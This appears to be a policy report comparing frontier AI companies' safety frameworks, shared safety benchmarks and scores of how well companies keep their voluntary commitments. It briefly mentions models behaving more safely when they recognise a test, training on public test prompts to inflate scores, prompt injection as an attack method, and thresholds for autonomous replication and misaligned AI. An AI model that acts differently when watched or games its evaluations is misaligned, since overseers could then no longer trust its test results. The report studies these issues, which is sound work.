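In November 2024 the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, published *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, which recommends five components: identifying risks, setting thresholds, assessing models, reducing risks and governing the whole process. The Forum drew on the Seoul commitments, its members' published frameworks and expert advice, and called the result a "preliminary consensus among member firms".

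A standard set by agreement can be low because it tends to leave out whatever the members disagree about. The Forum recommended that frameworks cover weapons and cyberattacks, but left out increasingly autonomous AI systems because there was no broad consensus on them. A year later, METR found that automated AI research was among the three most common subjects in frameworks, so a company that relied only on the Forum's list would have missed it.

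The Forum set a much higher standard for pausing. It recommended that companies commit to restricting development and release if safeguards are not ready, and claimed that this commitment was "present in all existing safety frameworks", of which there were only a handful at the time. In METR's later count of 12 frameworks, nine had conditions for halting release and eight had conditions for halting development. Only Cohere's had neither. Six had both, so on a strict reading only half met the Forum's recommendation by December 2025.

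The Frontier Model Forum later cited the 12 published frameworks as a sign of "growing industry consensus on responsible development practices". They show broad agreement that developers should publish a framework, but METR's count suggests much less agreement on when a developer should stop.

An outside body can choose more ambitious practices because it doesn't need every company's consent. Britain did this in 2023 with its menu of safety practices, and the Cambridge reviewers found that no company met all of them. Such a list gives companies a goal, though they may ignore it. A count of what companies already do is more realistic, but it shouldn't become the target, or companies will have little reason to do more than their competitors.

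### What companies took from one another

The evidence of borrowing comes mainly from dates and similar wording. The general model has a clear origin. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, the same year that METR proposed the idea, and hoped to give other companies an example to draw on. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, counts 11 companies that have since adopted similar frameworks in its analysis *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It also notes that the frameworks served as a foundation for laws in the United States and Europe.

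There are also signs that companies borrowed particular parts:

- In October 2024 Anthropic introduced Capability Reports on what its models could do and Safeguards Reports on how it protected them. Six months later, OpenAI added Safeguards Reports to its existing Capabilities Reports, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.
- Microsoft rates dangerous capabilities as low, medium, high or critical, the same four levels that OpenAI used in 2023. Microsoft is a close partner of OpenAI and had referred the British government to OpenAI's unfinished policy that year.
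- Amazon's "Critical Capability Thresholds" closely resemble Google DeepMind's earlier "Critical Capability Levels".

None of these similarities proves copying, because the companies read the same research and hire from one another. The matching report names are the most persuasive evidence of it.

A borrowed element can also stay in one company's policy after the company that introduced it has changed its own. Anthropic's first policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a threshold for stronger safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic downgraded this to a checkpoint that leads to more testing, because it had decided that the ability, at the level it first considered, did not need the stronger safeguards. METR's comparison of December 2025 still listed autonomous replication among Magic's main threats. Magic may have had its own good reasons for including it, or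 may have taken the idea from METR, but someone reading only Magic's policy wouldn't know that Anthropic had changed its mind.

Public bodies also borrowed from company frameworks. A month after Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, Britain published a list of practices whose first heading was "responsible capability scaling". The promises companies later made in Seoul included thresholds and a duty to stop, and the Forum matched each of the five components on its list to paragraphs of the Seoul text. Because the ideas on the Forum's list have passed through several organisations, a new company reading it may think they have more independent support than they do.

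Clauses that weaken a framework may spread in the same way. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as this does not raise the overall level of risk. Competitors' behaviour is now central to Anthropic's policy too. If each company can relax its rules when another does, one careless developer could lead several others to lower their standards.

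### A description that outlived the document

A public body that uses a company's framework as an example can end up describing an outdated version. In its January 2026 guidance, CAICT's advice on deciding how much risk is acceptable cites version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, but its description fits the December 2023 version.

| Feature | OpenAI in 2023 | OpenAI in 2025 | CAICT's description |
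|---|---|---|---|
| Risk areas | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; autonomy | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | The four areas from 2023 |
| Levels | Low, medium, high and critical | High and Critical thresholds | Four levels |
| Models that OpenAI may release | Medium risk or lower, after safeguards | High too, if safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk | Medium risk or lower |

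CAICT describes all three features as they were before they changed in 2025. It may have updated the citation in an older summary but not the text, or relied on someone else's account.

The day after the new version of OpenAI's framework came out, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI had removed persuasion from it. In 2023, OpenAI's highest level for persuasion was a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI said it removed persuasion because these risks did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found this argument unconvincing. He agreed that many persuasion problems need a society-wide response, but did not think this excused OpenAI from tracking them.

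The same mistake as CAICT's appears in Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), which described the Preparedness Framework as covering both "harmful persuasion" and "AI self-improvement". Persuasion was a category in the 2023 version and self-improvement is one in the 2025 version, but neither version includes both.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for its regulatory obligations. It has risk tiers for harmful manipulation, as well as for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI therefore now has a published policy on manipulation, though the policy is not part of version 2 of the Preparedness Framework.

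A Chinese company that followed CAICT's mistaken description of OpenAI's framework would hold back any model above medium risk, a stricter rule than OpenAI's current one. That might be a good outcome, but the company would have adopted the rule because it wrongly believed that a leading competitor had accepted the same limit. The error would also make readers think OpenAI is more cautious than it is. By September 2026, OpenAI was preparing to release a model at the Critical level, two levels above the highest that CAICT's description would allow.

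Guidance that copies a framework should give the version and the date the description was last checked against it. Anthropic makes this fairly easy by keeping old versions online, some with marked-up copies showing the changes. Even careful compilers can miss outdated text. METR's December 2025 comparison covers 12 frameworks, but a sentence in its summary still refers to "all three policies", apparently left over from the first edition in 2024.

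### Anthropic's rewrite of 2026

A change to a framework that others use as a model matters more when it affects the central promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with a policy that separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The strictest safety standards are now in the recommendations, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

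Anthropic's main reason is competition. It argues that if one company paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful developers "would set the pace" and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that the company also blamed the speed of AI development and the lack of consensus on federal regulation.

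The argument has some force, because a pause by one company might do little to reduce the total risk. But every developer can make the same argument, and if they all accept it, nobody stops. Anthropic tries to solve this problem with promises that depend on its competitors:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
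- If it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors have contained the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.
- If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so but won't necessarily delay.

These promises do not cover what may be the most likely case, in which a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards. They also require evidence about other companies' unreleased models, which Anthropic admits it will often lack. The two promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, defined as those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. A model that could help someone design a new biological weapon, but couldn't replace Anthropic's researchers, would not trigger either promise.

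The timing of the rewrite also invites suspicion. The old policy had a threshold for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its latest model had not crossed this threshold, but that it was getting harder to rule out a crossing with confidence. Two weeks later, the new policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one for automated research and a separate one for misaligned AI systems, which covers some of the same danger. Anthropic may have had good technical reasons for the change, but a threshold is less useful if a company can replace it just as its models get close.

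Mowshowitz credited Anthropic with announcing the change openly, but argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had broken promises people relied on, and that this would make future trust and coordination harder. He reported that Holden Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic after it made the original commitments, considered the earlier approach of specific commitments a mistake. GovAI was more sympathetic and, on balance, preferred honesty about a company's constraints to commitments the company would not follow in practice. It thought the overall effect would depend on how Anthropic applied the policy and how other companies reacted.

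GovAI is right that an unrealistic promise can mislead people, but Mowshowitz's objection is more serious for a framework that serves as a model. Other developers had seen the most safety-conscious company among them promise to stop if necessary, and they can now cite that company when they explain why they won't.

The new policy requires Anthropic to publish more. The company must issue a Risk Report every three to six months, explain why it is continuing despite the risks it has found, and let at least 200 employees read the full text. Outside review is required only if a report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for a review at any time.

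These reports can be candid. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rates it only "somewhat unlikely" that the way the company trained its models had given them hidden harmful tendencies. It also has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report, so readers can see when the standard has changed. The report is far more informative than the link Anthropic gave the OECD when asked how it classifies risks.

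Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with development. Its policy had always allowed this, as the company clarified in April. But the pause is narrower than the old pledge, which covered training as well as release, and it is unclear whether any part of the policy required it. If none did, Anthropic can end the pause when it chooses.

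## Building shared evaluation datasets and test methods

Most companies write and run their own tests of whether a model has reached a capability threshold, and report the results themselves. This makes rates of harmful answers very hard to compare between companies. A shared evaluation dataset helps because every company's model answers the same questions. Several such datasets exist, but the organizations that run them often keep the questions, the companies' scores or both private.

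### What a company should report about a test

Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, reports that its new model gave harmful answers to 2% of the prompts in a safety evaluation. A reader would need at least six more details to interpret this figure. The examples in the table are invented.

| Detail | What Larkfield could report | What it helps a reader judge |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Staff wrote 120 prompts and took 80 from a public collection | Whether the model could have seen the prompts in training |
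| Size | 200 prompts, one attempt at each | How much of the result could be luck |
| Risk categories | 50 prompts each on fraud, self-harm, malware and weapons | Which harms the test left out |
| Attack methods | 100 plain requests and 100 disguised as fiction | How hard the testers tried |
| Scoring rule | An answer is harmful if it contains a usable step; two people read each one | What counts as a failure |
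| Model version and settings | The version released in May, with its usual filters on | Whether the public uses the system that Larkfield tested |

Reporting the source of test prompts takes very little space. HKU Business School (2024) tested language models in English with 220 safety prompts and reported that most of the ordinary attacks came from two existing collections, Safety-Prompts and 100PoisonMpts. Its staff had reviewed these prompts and adapted them for English. Readers can look up both collections, but so can developers, so some of the models may have trained on similar prompts.

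Risk categories matter because organisations use the word "safety" for different things. FlagEval, a testing platform from the state-funded Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has a section on safety and values that covers help with cyberattacks. According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a study of government-linked Chinese institutions that work on AI safety, this section also covers whether a model "maliciously slanders the CCP". A developer could therefore raise its safety score by making its model more careful about politics.

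*ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) divides safety into 94 risks, including risks from robots, scientific research and catastrophes, and argues that existing tests cover too few risks and miss the newest ones. A long list makes omissions easier to spot. But an average over 94 risks could hide a very poor result on one of them, so a company should report the result for each risk separately.

The effect of an attack method is hard to interpret without the model's starting rate of harmful output. CAICT reported that a Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output rose by 200% when testers tried to lure it into misbehaving, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of political scientist Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter. This means the rate tripled, but it could have gone from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%.

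The scoring rule includes who or what applies it. Many tests use another AI model as the judge because people can't read a million answers. Suppose Larkfield's model gives 4 harmful answers to 200 prompts, and an automatic judge catches all 4 but wrongly flags 3% of the other 196. It would report about 10:

4 + (0.03 × 196) ≈ 10

A company should report how often its judge agrees with human readers and which part of the output it scored. CAICT and Ant Group examined the reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 model produces before it answers, and found that 6% of these reasoning processes involved sensitive categories. Someone who read only the final answers could have missed this. The company should also report how often the model refuses harmless requests, because a model that refuses every request would score perfectly on most tests of harmful answers.

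Companies often have several versions of a model, with and without filters, and a test result for one version is weak evidence about the others. Even the version being assessed may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. CAICT cites research in which models with strong reasoning and memory behaved more safely in tests. Testers who see signs that a model has recognised the test should report those signs with the score.

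### Four harmful answers against ten

Larkfield reports 4 harmful answers in 200 prompts (2%), and a competitor reports 10 in 200 (5%). These numbers are too small to support a claim that the competitor's model is more than twice as dangerous.

Each set of 200 prompts is a sample of all the things that people might ask. A different sample would have given slightly different counts. The standard error measures how much the gap would typically vary from sample to sample:

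√(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 200 + 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.018

Multiplying this by 1.96 gives an approximate 95% margin of 3.6 percentage points. The true gap could plausibly be anything from 6.6 points in Larkfield's favour to 0.6 points in the competitor's favour. Because this range includes zero, the test hasn't shown that either model is safer. The formula is also rough when one of the counts is as low as four.

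If each company increased its test to 1,000 prompts and the rates stayed the same, the counts would be 20 and 50 and the margin of error would shrink to about 1.6 points. The 3-point gap would then be good evidence of a real difference on that kind of prompt.

The two companies could also learn more from the original 200 prompts, as long as both used the same ones and kept the result for each prompt. Suppose the four prompts that Larkfield's model failed are among the ten that its competitor's model failed. The models then differ on six prompts, and Larkfield's did better on all six. If the models were equally safe, the chance of all six going the same way would be:

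2 × (1/2)⁶ = 1/32 ≈ 3%

This is fairly good evidence that Larkfield's model is safer on such prompts, even though the totals are still 4 and 10. A collecting body that asks only for totals loses this information. It could instead ask companies for a file listing a pass or fail for each numbered prompt, without publishing the prompts.

None of these calculations works if each company wrote its own prompts. Larkfield might have asked blunt questions that almost any model refuses, while its competitor hired experts to disguise theirs. Readers then couldn't interpret even a result of 4 against 60, because the competitor's test might have been harder. Statistical margins account for luck in the choice of prompts, but not for differences between the companies' tests.

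### How AIIA built its benchmark

CAICT released the first results of its AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024. It runs the benchmark with AIIA, the industry alliance, and more than 30 organisations helped launch it. The alliance gives CAICT access to companies that can contribute expertise and models. It also means that some developers may have helped write a test later used on their own models.

The benchmark now has more than a million test items and uses over 20 attack methods. These include prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. The items cover more than 30 types of safety problem under three broad headings:

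- basic prohibitions, which CAICT calls bottom lines and red lines;
- data security;
- social ethics.

If CAICT spread a million items evenly over 30 types, each type would have about 33,000, enough to measure fairly small differences between models. But many items could be versions of the same request. If every request appeared once with each of 20 attacks, the million items would contain only 50,000 different requests. A model that refuses one version is more likely to refuse the others, so these items would be less informative than a million unrelated questions.

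CAICT's set for models that write computer code has enough published detail for a closer look. CAICT took pieces of code from real open-source projects, turned them into risky examples and applied attack methods to produce malicious instructions. The result is more than 15,000 items, which cover nine programming languages, 14 basic uses and 13 attack methods. If the set included every combination, there would be:

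9 × 14 × 13 = 1,638 combinations

15,000 ÷ 1,638 ≈ 9 items for each

Nine items are too few to tell whether a model is weak against one attack in one language for one use. The set is better suited to broader questions, such as whether a model writes less secure code in one language than in another.

*SECODEPLT*, a separate benchmark for code security, argues that existing tests in this field trade quality against scale and often use imprecise scoring, such as fixed rules or judgments by language models. Its developers started with examples that people had checked by hand, then made controlled changes to create more examples with the same security problem. CAICT also built its items from real code, but it doesn't report how many of the 15,000 a person checked, which would be more useful than the total.

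In 2025 CAICT reorganised the benchmark into version 2.0, with five parts: content, protection, application, scenario and frontier. Besides testing for harmful text, the benchmark could test a company's safeguards or its products for a particular industry. CAICT has published little about how many items each part has or how it combines the scores.

Version 2.0 is easy to confuse with the programme of tests that CAICT offers companies in 2026, which also has five categories. They cover:

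1. the safety of the model itself;
2. development platforms;
3. applications, such as AI on smartphones;
4. the use of AI for security work;
5. infrastructure.

Judging by the names, only the application category has a clear counterpart. A company that announces it passed a CAICT safety test should therefore say which test, because a certificate for a smartphone feature is no evidence about the underlying model.

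### Who sees the companies' scores

ChinAI's *Abandoned?* checked three Chinese safety benchmarks in mid-2025 and found that only CAICT's was still being updated regularly, with new results every quarter. SuperCLUE-Safety had added no new models since January 2024, and the page for Flames, a test from the Shanghai AI Lab and Fudan University, had not changed since December 2023. Old tests become less useful as developers learn to pass them, so CAICT's regular updates are a strength.

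However, the topics tested vary from round to round. The first release covered unusual topics such as "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". In the last quarter of 2024, CAICT tested seven language models and nine models that also handle images against various attacks. The update for early 2025 reported only on hallucination, meaning false or invented statements. Ding concluded that the benchmark had shrunk, but later corrected himself because he had missed the detailed tests of coding models.

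In July 2025, CAICT tested 15 coding models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It classed one as controllable risk, three as low risk, nine as medium risk and two as high risk. The full results came out that November, according to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China.

These totals suggest that most of the tested models had significant weaknesses. But ChinAI notes that CAICT anonymises most of its results. Without names, the two high-risk models could be both of the DeepSeek models tested or just two of Alibaba's nine, a difference that would matter to a business choosing between these companies.

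All 15 models in one CAICT hallucination test had error rates above 10%, and the rates varied widely, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. This finding also gives the whole industry a reason to improve but puts no pressure on the company with the worst model.

CAICT can see every score, and companies presumably learn their own. Anonymity probably makes companies more willing to take part, and it lets CAICT publish poor results without embarrassing members of its alliance. In the 2026 programme, companies register their models, and CAICT tests them in June and July, then issues certificates and publicises results. The certificates should make more company names public, but they could also make the public picture too favourable if companies with weak models don't register, or if CAICT publicises only the models that pass. CAICT could prevent this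 by publishing how many models entered and how many failed.

A second body under the same ministry is building a similar test. In 2026 the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, which the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology leads, invited companies and experts to help create a safety benchmark for generative AI. The South China Morning Post reported that it would cover six dimensions:

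- content safety;
- value alignment;
- robustness;
- fairness;
- privacy protection;
- trustworthiness.

The plan lists 31 risks. Testers will combine human oversight with stress tests and automated fuzzing, which feeds a system many unusual inputs to find failures.

The centre justified the project by arguing that current frameworks don't meet complex safety needs. This looks like a criticism of existing benchmarks, including CAICT's. However, another test could make results even harder to compare. If a model does well on one benchmark and badly on the other, its developer can advertise the better result. The two bodies could reduce this problem by running the same few hundred prompts in both tests and publishing how closely the scores match.

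### Three ways to share a test

Other organisations divide the work differently. The table compares AIIA's benchmark with three international efforts.

| Programme | Who supplies the test data | Who runs the test | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIIA's AI Safety Benchmark | CAICT and partner organisations | CAICT | Overall findings, with most company results anonymous |
| AILuminate | MLCommons | MLCommons | Grades for each system, anonymous in the Chinese trial version |
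| Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot | Testers and companies, for each application | Specialist testing firms | A report on shared problems and good practice |
| Joint tests by AI safety institutes | The institutes | The institutes | Mainly findings about test methods |

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops tests for AI, created AILuminate to measure how often AI systems give harmful answers in 12 categories. MLCommons runs the test itself, so a company can't quietly retake it until it gets a good score. Evaluator models judge the answers, and each system receives one of five grades from "Poor" to "Excellent".

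MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* describes an early trial version in Simplified Chinese. The test is designed around a user with little or moderate knowledge who wants to hurt others or themselves. This is a sensible choice for a public chatbot, but the results can't be used to judge how the system would respond to an expert in microbiology. MLCommons tests whole systems, including any filters, which better reflects what customers will see than testing the bare model. It withheld the systems' names in this version because the benchmark was still under development.

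The grades compare a system with a reference built from two small models whose weights are public, so a system graded "Good" can still give many harmful answers. MLCommons' *General Purpose Ai Chat Benchmark 0.5 Zh Cn Practice Ensemble*, a sample report for an anonymous system, lists the grade boundaries for each type of harm. The "Good" band runs from 16.0% to 48.0% harmful answers for defamation, and from 22.8% to 68.4% for child sexual exploitation.

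In this practice version, a system could give harmful answers to nearly half of the prompts on defamation and still be graded "Good" in that category. The grade means the system performed about as well as the reference, which did badly on these difficult prompts. Two systems with harmful-answer rates of 17% and 47% would get the same grade, although the first is far safer. A relative scale is reasonable when nobody has agreed on an acceptable rate, but anyone quoting the grade should also quote the percentage.

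Singapore focused on products that businesses already use. Its media regulator and the AI Verify Foundation launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025 to help develop norms for testing generative AI applications. The pilot paired companies that use AI with specialist testing firms. A hospital's tool for summarising medical records and a bank's customer-service chatbot can fail in different ways, so a single fixed dataset would not test either one well.

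This approach produces more useful tests for each company, but the results can't be used for ranking. Scores from two chatbots that were asked different questions can't be compared, just as Larkfield's and its competitor's couldn't. The public report is therefore most useful as advice on how to test. Singapore also offers free testing tools that any organisation can run on its own systems, including Project Moonshot for language models.

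Japan is trying to combine the two approaches by writing common tests for one industry at a time. Japan's AI Safety Institute (2025) set up a working group in which private companies help write evaluation guides with scenarios, datasets and tools. The group started with healthcare and robotics. In healthcare, it proposed checking whether a system gives inconsistent answers to the same input, invents facts or fails to mask personal information.

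The institute acknowledged that businesses hesitate to adopt AI partly because there is no clear standard for how much safety is enough. This problem affects every test in this section. A dataset can show that a tool for summarising medical records leaves out an important item in 1% of cases, but doctors and regulators still have to decide whether that is acceptable.

The international network of AI safety institutes brings together government-backed bodies that test advanced AI. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* recorded that China was outside the network in 2024, so CAICT was not part of its early work. In their first joint exercise, presented that November, institutes tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, to see how their different methods affected the results. They could test it without special access because its weights were public. A later exercise covered ten languages.

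The joint tests are a poor guide to which company is safest, since the institutes were mainly checking their own methods. But this work has to come before comparing companies. If two competent institutes test the same model and get different scores, a difference between two companies' self-reported scores deserves very little confidence.

### The New Delhi commitments

Companies also made promises about testing at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) counts 13 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic and Meta, while an early press list had nine.

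The companies' first promise is to publish anonymous totals of usage data so that policymakers can study AI's effects on jobs, skills and productivity. The second is to strengthen testing in languages and cultures that existing tests neglect.

Usage data could make safety tests more realistic. If a company found that many people in Kenya asked its chatbot about medicines in Swahili, testers would know to include such questions. But totals can hide rare and dangerous uses. A report that 8% of conversations concern health wouldn't show whether a handful of users had asked how to make a poison.

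The promise on languages addresses a serious gap. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) cites Microsoft's finding that many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one evaluation benchmark. Translating an English test doesn't solve the problem. For example, tuberculosis is common in India and much rarer in parts of the West, so a translated American health test might barely mention it. A model could score well on that test and still give Indian patients poor advice.

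Bhatia and colleagues point to Samiksha, a set of tests that Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project developed with community health workers in India. The workers knew which terms people used and how long they wanted answers to be. This kind of work is slower than translation, but it produces questions that patients might really ask.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell thought it a good sign that there were any commitments at all, according to Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*. But Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute objected that the official outcome left out risks that people had discussed urgently at the summit, such as child safety and loss of control. His objection is fair, since a company could keep both commitments without testing for either risk.

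There is little public evidence of what the commitments have changed. Anthropic began publishing data on how people use its models in February 2025, a year before the summit, so another edition would keep the first promise without showing that the promise had any effect. The signatories do not appear to have published a common list of languages or comparable results for the second promise. Two months after the summit, Bhatia and colleagues were still urging companies to publish detailed results regularly and allow independent testing. They also warned that companies offering access to researchers can choose who evaluates them.

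A working group at the summit proposed an AI Safety Commons, a shared global collection of resources for testing AI in developing countries. It could give smaller companies tests in their own languages that many couldn't afford to write themselves. The organisers would first have to decide how much of the collection to make public.

### Secret questions and open methods

Keeping test questions private stops developers from training on them, even by accident. HKU Business School (2024) explained in an assessment of Chinese-language models that exam questions are easy to find online and end up in training data, which makes models appear more capable than they are. In its English-language tests, the school used very recent news stories for summarising tasks because the models were unlikely to have seen them.

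A developer could train its model to refuse the exact prompts in a public dataset of safety tests. The model's score would improve, but a user who worded the same request differently might still get a harmful answer. The developer might not realise that the score had become misleading.

Some questions are also dangerous to publish. A detailed prompt about modifying a virus could reveal which step is difficult, and the scoring guide might contain the correct answer. For these questions, the risk to the public outweighs the benefit of letting everyone check the test.

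Keeping a test secret also has drawbacks. Outsiders can't find badly translated prompts, wrong answers or missing categories in a test they have never seen. A developer with a low score can't tell whether its model or the test was at fault. Readers have to trust the organisation that runs the test, which is harder when its partners include companies that take it. For example, *Chinese SafetyQA* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual knowledge about safety with about 2,000 questions, was created mainly by researchers from Alibaba and CAICT. Alibaba's models later made up nine of the 15 in CAICT's coding test. Because the published paper gives the dataset's size and categories, other researchers can examine the work despite this connection.

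An organisation can keep its test questions private and still publish the six details readers need, along with a few harmless examples. It can also release its testing software, as Britain's AI Security Institute did with Inspect, which other testers can use with their own questions.

Splitting the dataset would allow more openness. Suppose a test has 2,000 prompts, none of them hazardous. The organisers choose 500 at random for a public practice set and keep the other 1,500 secret. Companies can study the practice set, report errors and check that their systems work with the test. Official scores come only from the secret prompts.

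This split also helps to detect whether a developer has trained its model on the test prompts. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 1% of the public prompts and 6% of the secret ones. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because the 95% margin of error is about 1.5 percentage points. The developer has probably trained the model on the public set, deliberately or by accident.

The organisers could replace 300 of the secret prompts every three months and publish the old ones. Outsiders could then check past scores, and developers would gain little by training on prompts that no longer count. The organisers would have to keep enough of the same prompts from one round to the next to tell whether higher scores came from better models or easier prompts.

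Hazardous questions need stricter treatment, so a government institute with secure facilities could hold them, test models from several companies and publish only each company's result and the general subject of the questions. To guard against mistakes or favouritism, a second institute could review the questions and repeat a sample of the tests. Companies would have to give both institutes access to the model version they plan to release, with and without its filters.

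## Measuring whether companies keep their promises

A shared test can measure how a model behaves, but many safety promises are about what the company does, such as hiring outside testers or limiting who can copy its model weights. Researchers check whether companies keep these promises mainly by reading what they publish and giving each company a compliance score, the share of a rubric's points that it earns. OpenAI received 83%, 33% and a C in three sets of scores published since 2025. The results differ mostly because the assessors chose to measure different things.

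### From a promise to a percentage

An assessor starts by splitting a promise into indicators, small claims that a reader can mark as met or unmet. A promise to red-team models might become one indicator for tests by staff and another for tests by outside experts. The assessor then sets a rule about evidence: which documents count, up to what date, and what mark a company gets if there are none. After marking each indicator and deciding how much weight it carries, the assessor takes the average:

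score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here s is the mark for an indicator, from 0 to 1, and w is its weight.

Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, has promised to red-team its models and to publish a report on each one. It meets both red-teaming indicators. The reporting promise has four indicators (abilities, limits, unsuitable uses and safety test results), and Larkfield has published only its model's abilities. If all six indicators have the same weight, Larkfield scores 50%:

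(1 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 0) ÷ 6 = 50%

If the two promises have the same weight instead, it scores 62.5%:

(2/2 + 1/4) ÷ 2 = 62.5%

Both methods are reasonable, and nothing about Larkfield has changed. The rule about what counts as evidence can affect the score even more. Larkfield's two red-teaming points come from one sentence in its disclosure. If the assessor required a dated test report, Larkfield would lose both points and its score would fall to 1/6, or about 17%.

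### Sixteen companies and the White House promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that signed the White House commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators taken from their wording, and gave each company a 1 or a 0 on each indicator. They accepted only evidence that the company itself had published by 31 December 2024, so leaks and press reports didn't count. A company got a 0 on an indicator if its documents were inadequate or if the researchers found none.

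OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%. The average was 53%, although the published abstract by Wang and colleagues gives 52%.

| Promise | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarks and records of origin | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
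| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Red teaming | 3 | 35% |
| AI for large social problems | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who find flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 23% |

All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps market the models. Only Google and Inflection earned the point for empowering trust and safety teams. To get it, a company had to identify such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested for all the dangers listed in the red-teaming promise.

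Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, but the paper gives two sets of figures. The abstract reports an average of 17%, with 11 companies at zero, while the detailed tables show an average of 23%, with ten at zero. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which gets all three points in the tables and none in the abstract. By either count, most of the companies had published nothing adequate about how they protect their weights. The promise also suits some of them poorly, since several signatories largely use other companies' models.

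Two of the researchers marked every indicator separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 marks, or 76%. Two people tossing coins would agree about half the time, so the 76% overstates how closely their judgments matched. The whole group settled the other 117 marks by discussion, an average of about seven per company. OpenAI leads Anthropic by one point out of 30, so deciding a single disputed mark differently could have erased the lead.

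Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% and the other companies 41%. The scoring explains a little of this gap. One indicator, worth about three percentage points, was whether a company belonged to a forum that shares information about risks, and companies met it largely by belonging to the Frontier Model Forum.

OpenAI's score of 83% is based on what the company had published by the end of 2024. It doesn't show how OpenAI behaved in 2026 or how it would score under the same rubric today. Nvidia, for example, published its safety framework in 2025, too late to count toward its score.

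Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them, and that companies report on each promise, perhaps six months after making it. Anthropic already has a web page that lists its voluntary commitments beside the steps it has taken on each. The page is the company's own account, but assessors who use it don't have to search hundreds of documents and guess which ones the company considers relevant.

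### Twelve frameworks against the standards of other industries

A company can keep a promise to publish a safety framework even if the framework is poor. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI, graded the contents of the 12 frameworks that companies had published.

The researchers used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. One criterion is whether a company states the maximum risk it will accept in each domain, perhaps as an amount of economic damage from cyberattacks. They gave each framework one of seven marks on each criterion, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary treatment. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" doing something. The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total.

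| Company | Governance | Treating risks | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% | 18% |
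| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
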